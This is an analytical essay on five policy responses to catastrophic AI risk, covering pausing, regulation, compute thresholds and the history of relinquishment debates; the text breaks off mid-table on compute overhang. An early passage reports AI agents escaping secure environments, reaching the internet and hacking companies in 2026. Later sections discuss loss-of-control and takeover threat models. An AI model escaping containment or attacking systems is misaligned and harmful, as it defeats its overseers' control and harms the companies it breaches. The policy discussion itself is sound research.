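# Slow down, regulate, anticipate, accelerate or decrease: five responses to catastrophic risk from AI

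## The five responses and the two questions that separate them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause, or help people to cause, an event that kills or gravely harms very large numbers of people. People who take this risk seriously disagree sharply about the remedy. Some want to slow AI development down, some want to regulate it, and some want to anticipate the dangers and prepare for them. Others want to accelerate development because they think faster progress is safer. A smaller group wants to decrease the technology, often together with the economy that drives it. This working classification does not come from a single author, although it overlaps with older lists of responses to dangerous technologies. Most real programmes draw on more than one of the five responses.

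The choice has become a practical one. By December 2026 the most capable AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little human supervision, and they do not always stay where their developers put them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 agents from the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into companies. Governments have also started to influence how quickly models are released. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request. Anthropic had earlier received a similar directive about two of its own models.

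### What people fear

There is no agreed number of deaths that makes a disaster a catastrophe. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This threshold is low compared with the research literature, where "catastrophe" usually means something on the scale of a pandemic or a war.

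Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this definition from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. It includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. An engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Someone who worries mainly about extinction may accept a long delay in new medicines or substantial lost growth to avoid it, while someone who worries about smaller disasters will give those drawbacks more weight.

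Most accounts describe a handful of routes to disaster. One is deliberate misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Humans may also lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain it. Races between developers, or between states, may push each of them to release systems it knows to be unsafe, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The last route is gradual erosion, in which institutions stop answering to people because they no longer need people to function. Hendrycks and his co-authors add organisational accidents, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

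The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, cites documented cases of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. It concluded in February 2026 that existing systems still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. The break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later were serious failures of containment, but not the lasting loss of control that the definition describes.

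Gradual erosion takes more explaining than the other routes because it requires neither malicious people nor a rebellious AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of US national income and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so firms have to care what consumers want. Governments are funded largely by taxes on citizens who work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, workers no longer receive most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, because the companies that gain can spend their new wealth on shaping policy and opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process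 could end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Kasirzadeh draws a similar line between "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a premise shared by Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Proposals to slow or shrink AI would change that premise. Still, a pause of a few months would do little against erosion that takes decades, though it might do a great deal if the danger came from one particular model about to enter training.

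### The five responses

**Slowing down** means lowering the rate at which AI capabilities grow so that safety research and law can catch up. The value of any delay depends on how people use the time. The mildest form is pacing, which lets development continue under a speed limit. A pause temporarily stops the training of models above a stated level, and a halt is an enforced, open-ended stop that ends only when stated conditions are met. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic, an AI developer, asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors.

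**Regulation** puts binding rules on how developers build, test and release their systems. It may slow them down as a side effect, but a rule can be effective without doing so. California's law, for instance, doesn't limit how fast developers can train frontier models, but it requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

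**Anticipate.** The aim is to work out in advance what could go wrong and prepare defences, on the assumption that some safeguards will fail. A government might strengthen hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted cyberattacks before such attacks become common. Bengio and colleagues call this societal resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" facing anyone who prepares early. Because AI changes quickly and evidence about its harms arrives slowly, early action may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

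**Accelerate.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress could make humanity safer. They reason that it may raise the danger in the short run, but it shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. Their argument concerns technology across the board, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safe, and part of it depends on governments choosing good safety policies as they grow richer. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology and above all AI to advance with little restraint, would favour measures such as quicker permits for data centres. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) would selectively fund protective technologies, such as better vaccines or more secure software.

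**Decrease.** Decreasing AI means having fewer or less powerful systems, using less hardware and energy for them, and, in many versions, shrinking the economy that supports them. One such measure would be a limit on data centres' electricity use that falls every year. This response draws on the older ideas of relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a technology that people judge too dangerous, and degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption, mainly in rich countries, for ecological and social ends.

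Decreasing AI is easily confused with slowing it down. Slowing down reduces the rate of growth, so the technology may still end up far larger than it is today, while decreasing makes it smaller. Suppose that the computing power behind the largest AI model grows fourfold every year, reaching 64 times its present level after three years. If a rule slows this growth to a doubling each year, computing power still reaches 8 times its present level. A three-year pause keeps it at the present level, but it can grow again afterwards. A rule that halves it each year reduces it to one eighth. For somebody who objects to the energy that AI consumes, or to a society's dependence on it, slower growth only postpones the problem.

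### How fast, and in whose hands?

The five responses differ mostly on two questions: how fast AI capabilities should advance (speed), and who or what should decide which AI systems get built (direction). Markets can decide through what customers buy and investors fund. Companies can decide, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next frontier model to January 2027. States can also decide, as can citizens through elections, referendums or assemblies.

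Another answer, called technological determinism, is that nobody decides, because technology follows its own course and people can only adapt. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk, says that the field's dominant approach appears committed to this view and calls the approach undemocratic. The criticism matters most for the "decrease" response, since people who believe that nobody can hold a technology back will never seriously consider a proposal to shrink it. Races do give determinism some support. Hendrycks and colleagues note that when many groups can each release a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may settle the matter for everyone. Nobody directs the outcome in that case, but an agreement that bound all the groups could change it.

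Survey results offer some evidence that speed and direction are separate issues, since people can agree on who should manage AI's risks while disagreeing about how fast it should progress. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters whether AI progress should pause, slow down, keep its pace or accelerate, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should manage the risks. More than half of each group favoured managing the risks through international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the researchers would have left it to technology companies. Voters leaned further than researchers towards slowing or pausing AI progress rather than maintaining or accelerating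 it.

The researchers' answers warrant some caution, because only 120 of the 8,000 the team contacted agreed to take part, and opinions may have changed since 2024. The questionnaire also gave respondents no way to ask for less AI than already existed or to say that markets should guide its development.

The table sets out how advocates of each response typically answer, though individual writers depart from it.

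| Response | How fast should AI advance? | Who or what should direct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | More slowly, or not at all for a time | States, or developers acting together |
| Regulate | As fast as the rules permit | States, through law |
| Anticipate | Often takes the speed as given | Governments and researchers direct the defences more than AI itself |
| Accelerate | Faster, or faster for protective technologies | Markets in the unrestricted version; deliberate choice in the defensive one |
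| Decrease | Backwards, to a smaller scale | Citizens and states, through political decisions |

"Regulate" and "anticipate" are the least specific about speed, which helps explain why they combine so easily with the other responses. Supporters of "accelerate" disagree about direction. Those who believe in unrestricted progress and those who believe in defensive acceleration both want to go faster, but the defensive camp wants people to choose what to speed up, which brings it closer to many regulators.

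### One limit, several purposes

You can't tell from a measure's name which response it serves. One example is a legal limit on training compute, the computing power used to train a model. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

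California uses this number to regulate. A developer may cross the threshold but then takes on duties. These are heavier for companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state about the risks of models that they use internally. Under the law, a state department must also review the definition every year from 2027 so that it keeps up with the frontier.

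Lawmakers could make the same 10^26 operations a limit that no one may exceed. Raising the limit by a modest fixed amount each year would slow AI down. Keeping it only until laboratories had better screening for dangerous DNA orders and utilities had repaired their software would allow time to prepare. Lowering it every year, along with a limit on the total stock of AI chips, would scale AI back. Even an accelerationist might use the number to guarantee that everything below it stays free of new duties; California's legislators wrote that they wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

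How much a flaw in measuring computing power matters also depends on the purpose of the rule. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers increasingly improve their systems by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer, and California's count leaves that power out. The gap is tolerable for a while in a reporting rule, since regulators still learn about the largest training runs. A ceiling meant to slow or shrink AI would have to limit the data centres that run the models as well as the training runs, because capabilities would otherwise keep rising.

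## From 1980 to 2022: giving technologies up, steering them, and the first lists of responses

When only a few laboratories or firms work on a new technology, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem of timing the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

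More research at the outset would not remove the early ignorance. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and arrange their social and economic lives around it. Collingridge therefore looked for ways to keep a mature technology changeable. He recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct, and his case studies trace how entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale take that freedom away. For example, a hospital that introduces AI diagnosis can go back only if it has kept enough radiologists to work without it.

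Later scholars have questioned the dilemma. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and gives reasons to doubt that they still hold now that science and industry work together so differently. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge much more readily than they engage with his work, which may be why the problem is much better known than the remedy. The remedy also works only for mistakes that a society survives.

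### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that people would not get a second attempt with some technologies. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had unsettled Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil expected humans to become robots or merge with them, and Joy respected his judgement.

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. He grouped together genetic engineering, robotics (including intelligent machines) and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules). He reasoned that, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a molecular machine or a robot might copy itself and spread.

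Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy argued that the new technologies would need neither, nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also saw no natural point at which development would stop. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, through small steps that each looked sensible. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot.

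Joy considered two ways of living with the danger, moving into space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the problems might follow those who left. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield that would act as a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it could attack the living world it was meant to protect. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

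Joy cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning was that these weapons were hard to create but would then be easy to copy, so American research would mainly help future enemies. International conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large civilian markets. He thought it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report violations even if doing so harmed them personally.

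In his essay, Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy condemned Kaczynski but saw some merit in his reasoning. The scenario resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors described in 2025. Joy also wanted people to find outlets for their creativity beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth", an idea that links relinquishment to degrowth.

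The weakest step in Joy's argument is his dismissal of defences. He generalised from missile defence and one imaginary system, although vaccines and disease monitoring protect people without creating a comparable danger. His forecasts also illustrate Collingridge's problem. He thought it quite likely that a breakthrough within 20 years would make molecular "assemblers" possible, machines that could build almost anything, but it did not happen. A ban adopted in 2000 would have rested partly on this mistaken forecast. His expectations about intelligent machines have proved much more accurate.

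### Would a ban work?

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on Extropy.org a few weeks after Joy's essay, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about future technologies. Other critics went into more detail, and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises several of them. This survey is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of fields.

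Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields. He supported "fine-grained relinquishment", under which society bans some dangerous aspects of a technology and lets general work on it continue. For instance, a government might ban experiments that make viruses more contagious but allow other virology research. Kurzweil also wanted research into defensive uses, which a broad ban would stop. A country that gave up genetic engineering could be unable to make a vaccine against a virus engineered elsewhere.

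The sociologist James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves the work to other countries. He thought biological weapons were a poor precedent, because no country has given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine development, and none should. He added that with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous research.

A ban might also lead people to do the research in secret. The economist James Miller thought AGI was so easy to pursue secretly that most countries might break a treaty against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less certain, since frontier research usually takes large investments that outsiders might detect. Their point is stronger now that training a frontier model can occupy thousands of chips for months. A smaller project, or work to improve an existing model, would be easier to hide.

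Hughes's point about relocation is strong against a ban in one country but weak against one that every capable country joins. His point about dividing lines applies to any ban. Joy had anticipated it, writing that compliance becomes harder to verify the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. It is also a problem for Kurzweil's narrower proposal, because banning only the dangerous aspects of AI research requires being able to say which those are.

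### Order rather than speed

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a way to influence technology without giving up any large field. Under his principle of differential technological development, people should delay dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower it. He gave examples in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He advised researchers not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because this method would produce bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. He preferred that they work on monitoring disease outbreaks or detecting secret weapons programmes.

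Bostrom applied the principle to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he combined it with the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, he suggested, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, a laboratory that abandons a dangerous project only postpones the result. The conjecture comes close to the technological determinism that Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp later criticised in *Democratising Risk*. Bostrom's principle doesn't depend on the conjecture, but the conjecture explains why he attaches so much importance to the order in which technologies arrive, since that is all people can influence if every technology will arrive eventually.

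Suppose that a method for making a deadly virus will arrive in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen. The world is then exposed for five years, and if the chance of an attack is 2% each year, the total risk is about 10%. Doubling the speed of all research halves the exposure and cuts the risk to about 5%, while halving the speed doubles the exposure and raises the risk to about 18%. In both cases the virus still arrives before the vaccine. Delaying only the virus by five years, or bringing only the vaccine forward by five, removes the exposure.

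The example may understate how much overall speed matters, because it assumes the yearly danger stays the same whenever the virus arrives. Bostrom notes that civilisation may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions. If it is, a later arrival has some value even when the order doesn't change.

Applying the principle requires knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous, which brings back Collingridge's problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might make AGI more dangerous by connecting more machines for it to reach, or might make the networks harder to attack. Bostrom concedes that the principle offers no lasting solution where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even once both technologies are mature. Supporters of defensive acceleration have since built a programme on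 the half of the principle that calls for speeding some technologies up.

### Technologies that people held back

The completion conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. A technology that people have avoided for a century may still arrive in the next one. History can at least show whether people have ever held back a useful technology, and for how long.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wanted AGI research to stop, cited several cases of societies giving up technologies. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat his examples and object to each. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, but it has a navy today. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but it was using them again by the Second World War. Western countries abandoned the insecticide DDT and the refrigerant gases called CFCs, but these had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. McKibben also cited the rejection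 of genetically modified crops, though American farmers grow them widely.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. Joy recounts that Manhattan Project scientists kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for building it, and that a plan for international control of nuclear technology failed at the United Nations in 1946. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, as Bostrom observes, only nine states had nuclear weapons, nobody believed that any private group had ever owned one, and no country had used one in war since 1945. Treaties contributed to this, and so did physics, because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

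None of these cases refutes the conjecture, because in each of them people restrained the use or spread of something already invented. But the cases do count against the looser belief that restraint never works. They also suggest that restraint comes easily when a substitute exists, when the technology serves a narrow purpose, or when those who give it up lose little. Advanced AI meets none of these conditions, since it has many uses and could bring wealth and military power to whoever leads.

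Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that no society has ever successfully given up a general-purpose technology like AGI "for good". Japan's long abstention from firearms should discourage somebody who hopes to give up AGI forever, but somebody who wants a few decades for safety research could regard it as a success.

### Two maps of the options

By December 2014, when Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey first appeared, there were enough proposals for dealing with AGI that they needed sorting. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill ten million people or more, and they divided the proposals into three groups according to where each one acts.

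Societal proposals call for people and institutions to ignore the problem, integrate AGI into society, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or give up the technology. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer or having other AGIs watch it. Internal constraints shape what an AGI is motivated to do. A developer might design it to learn human values, or give it goals so easily satisfied that it gains little from seizing more resources.

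Regulation and relinquishment are therefore close to each other in the first group and differ mostly in degree. Under regulation, the survey lists review boards that could forbid a risky project, international surveillance, and differential technological progress. It also describes a treaty proposed by the legal scholar Grant Wilson that would require states to regulate a line of research, or temporarily prohibit it (in effect, a pause), once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

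Sotala and Yampolskiy class outright bans and limits on hardware as relinquishment. The programmer Anthony Berglas had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, though he later decided such limits could not work. The writer Gwern Branwen thought chips were a promising target because progress in computing depends on a few very expensive factories that nobody could build in secret.

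The survey has no separate heading for slowing down or for acceleration, but its discussion of differential progress includes an early argument for speed. According to this argument, developers might do better to work on AGI soon, while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual, because once cheap computing power is plentiful, whoever writes the right software could run thousands or millions of AGIs at once.

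Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, though they had doubts about whether it was feasible. They thought an arms race between countries was one of the worst possible outcomes, and they noted that international regulation had succeeded for many technologies. They rejected relinquishment as unworkable because they thought it had the same difficulties as regulation in a more severe form. The two options differ less than they implied, because regulation strong enough to prevent an arms race would need much of the same inspection and agreement as a ban. They preferred more research into safe AGI, with measures such as confinement to help careful teams in the meantime.

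Careful teams are not the only ones, however. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort proposals by whether they protect the world from every AI or only from a particular one. A local solution explains how to confine a specific system or align it with human wishes. A company might do this perfectly and still have no means of stopping a reckless rival. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous, and Turchin and his co-authors found far fewer proposals of this sort. They divide them into four groups:

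- no AI, because a ban or some other obstacle prevents it;
- one AI, the first superintelligent system, which stops anybody from creating another;
- many AIs that keep each other in check, like a police force;
- humans who become part of AI systems or use them to enhance themselves.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had already warned that making some AGIs safe would not be enough, but they did not organise their survey around the point. Turchin and colleagues did, and so they classify some proposals differently. The 2014 survey lists the "AGI Nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would watch over the Earth and block more dangerous ones, among the internal constraints, while Turchin and colleagues treat it as a way of governing the whole world. A ban also has a better standing in their scheme, because it is one of only four routes to global safety and all four require something extraordinary,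 such as the second route's transfer of control of the planet to a single machine.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom approaches the same global problem without tying it to AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

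Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret or confiscate all the glass, but physicists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and glass is everywhere. A few of the world's billions of people would be willing to destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and hundreds of cities might be lost. Nuclear weapons turned out to be difficult to build, but nobody knew they would be until physicists had done the research.

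Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary widely, with a few who would accept great destruction even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

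He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Small groups gain the means of mass destruction, and a few want to use them | Intensive policing in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain by using a destructive capability | Global governance |
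| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global governance, with enforcement at home |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People act in good faith and misjudge a hidden danger | Greater caution, provided nobody careless follows |

In his account, AI falls mainly under type 2a. A developer leading the race to superintelligence may have to choose between releasing a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled this situation mathematically.

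Bostrom rejects giving up technology altogether, because it would require a near-halt to invention everywhere and because he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Limited restraint and differential development can gain time. Making people less violent would help little against type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of potential destroyers might cut that risk by only 5 or 10%, because we don't know how many destroyers a future technology would require. If the number required could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the potential destroyers reduces their number by only about 0.3 of one power, which is 5 to 10% of the range.

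That leaves policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He argues that states would need this power before a black ball appeared, because building such a system takes years and a recipe for mass destruction could spread in days. Global governance would have to be strong enough to settle the gravest conflicts between states and to compel reluctant states to police their own citizens. In principle, one dominant superpower could provide it.

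The obvious danger is a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that a dictator could later use a surveillance system that had been built but never switched on, and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He names other drawbacks too. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, people who know they are being recorded might become more guarded and conventional, and a world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The strength of his case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he gives no probability.

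The economist Robin Hanson criticized that gap in a reply called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer attacks, though many people in technology believe this. He also cited the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, meaning that rules designed around very unlikely extremes tend to work badly the rest of the time.

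The demand for universal surveillance comes from wanting protection against every conceivable black ball, but guarding against a particular one can be much less intrusive. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. The comparable measure for AI would be to monitor the large data centres that train frontier models. This would not intrude on private life, but it would stop working once dangerous systems could run on an ordinary computer.

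### Slowing down reconsidered

By 2022, the literature contained careful arguments against abandoning technology forever but very little about delaying AI temporarily. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had been too quick to rule out delay. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the essay on 22 December 2022 and summarised it as a reply to "18 or so reasons to reflexively dismiss slowing down AI".

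Katja Grace starts from the fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes control of the world and kills everyone. To prevent this, some people try to build another machine that would take control sooner without killing anyone. The alternative is to avoid building such machines at all, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. She thinks this idea is basic enough to deserve at least a hearing, and easier to imagine happening than a race to take control of the world.

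She also noticed a double standard. Researchers are eager to tackle enormous technical obstacles to making AI safe, but they tend to treat obstacles to slowing AI down, such as competition between companies, as reasons to give up. She argues that it is far from obvious that slowing down is much harder than designing an acceptably safe machine capable of taking over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

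The argument is comparative. It includes no estimate of how long anyone could delay AI or how much safer a delay would make it, so it supports serious study of the option more than any particular policy. But it does reveal a weakness in the earlier surveys, which focused on whether relinquishment could last forever and included little about the possible benefits of a delay of five or ten years.

Some readers admired the essay but did not favour slowing down. One worried that a campaign would require alliances with people who cared little about extinction, and that careful thinking would suffer. Another objection was that computing power would keep accumulating during a delay, so a dangerous system built afterwards would have more of it to use and might take over more easily.

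## 2023: the call for a pause and the case for and against slowing down

Three months after Katja Grace published her essay, thousands of people publicly called for the kind of delay she had wanted others to consider. They signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, in mid-March.

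The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols under independent oversight, and these protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could continue. The signatories also asked policymakers to create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, hold developers liable for harm and fund safety research. They wanted to slow AI down partly to regulate it and prepare for it. Their precedents included human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous.

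The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Developers kept training more powerful models after the letter, no government imposed a moratorium, and in July 2023 Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI. The signatories could not enforce their request, and the letter included no way to judge whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

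Some people who feared AI thought the request too weak. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME on 29 March 2023 why he had not signed. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that the signatories were "asking for too little". He was worried about AI smarter than humans, and argued that nobody could calculate in advance when a system would become dangerous, so a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

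### PauseAI

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its October 2024 proposal kept the letter's threshold but replaced the six-month pause with an indefinite halt (PauseAI, 2024). Training of more powerful general systems would stop until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, and would never resume if that proves impossible.

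PauseAI is also more exact about what it would forbid. A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10^12 parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), if its training takes over 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if people expect it to outperform GPT-4. The limit on operations is a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

The letter's signatories appealed to laboratories first, while PauseAI wants a treaty signed by all UN member states. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve the release of models and any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, a thousandth of its proposed ceiling, so the agency would review many small models too. Inspectors could find forbidden runs by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use, visiting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers.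 The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images.

PauseAI expects training costs to fall until somebody could build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips. These measures go well beyond a pause on large models and come close to the relinquishment that Bill Joy proposed in 2000.

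### How a delay could lower the risk

The general argument for slowing down has five steps.

1. A future AI system could cause a catastrophe unless people first learn how to control it and institutions learn how to supervise its developers.
2. This work takes calendar time, and money shortens it only a little. Researchers have to run experiments and learn from the failures, legislatures have to debate laws, and regulators have to hire and train inspectors.
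3. Faster growth in capabilities brings the dangerous system closer and leaves less time for the work.
4. Delaying the system adds time.
5. If people use the added time to do the work, the risk falls.

Suppose a dangerous AI system will arrive in four years, but the safety work needed to control it will take six. People will then live with the system for two years before they know how to control it. Delaying the system by two years closes that gap, while delaying it by six months leaves a gap of a year and a half. But if a rule makes both the system and the safety work take 50% longer, the system arrives after six years and the safety work is ready after nine, so the gap grows to three years.

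The example shows why the second and fifth steps matter most. Some safety work requires trained models as well as time, because researchers learn a good deal by studying how the most capable ones fail. Many supporters of delay therefore think a one-month pause is more useful later, when models closely resemble the dangerous ones and governments can see the danger more clearly. Developers could also use the added time to prepare the next, larger training run instead of working on safety.

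### Overhang

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Critics of a pause fear that people would have less time to adapt to such a jump than to steady progress.

Whether a jump happens depends on what the pause covers and what comes after it. Suppose the largest training run now uses one unit of compute, and without any rule this would quadruple every year. The table compares four cases, three of which include a two-year ban on larger runs.

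| Case | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Two-year pause on larger runs, while companies keep adding chips | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Two-year pause on larger runs and on adding chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Two-year pause on larger runs, then a limit of fourfold growth a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

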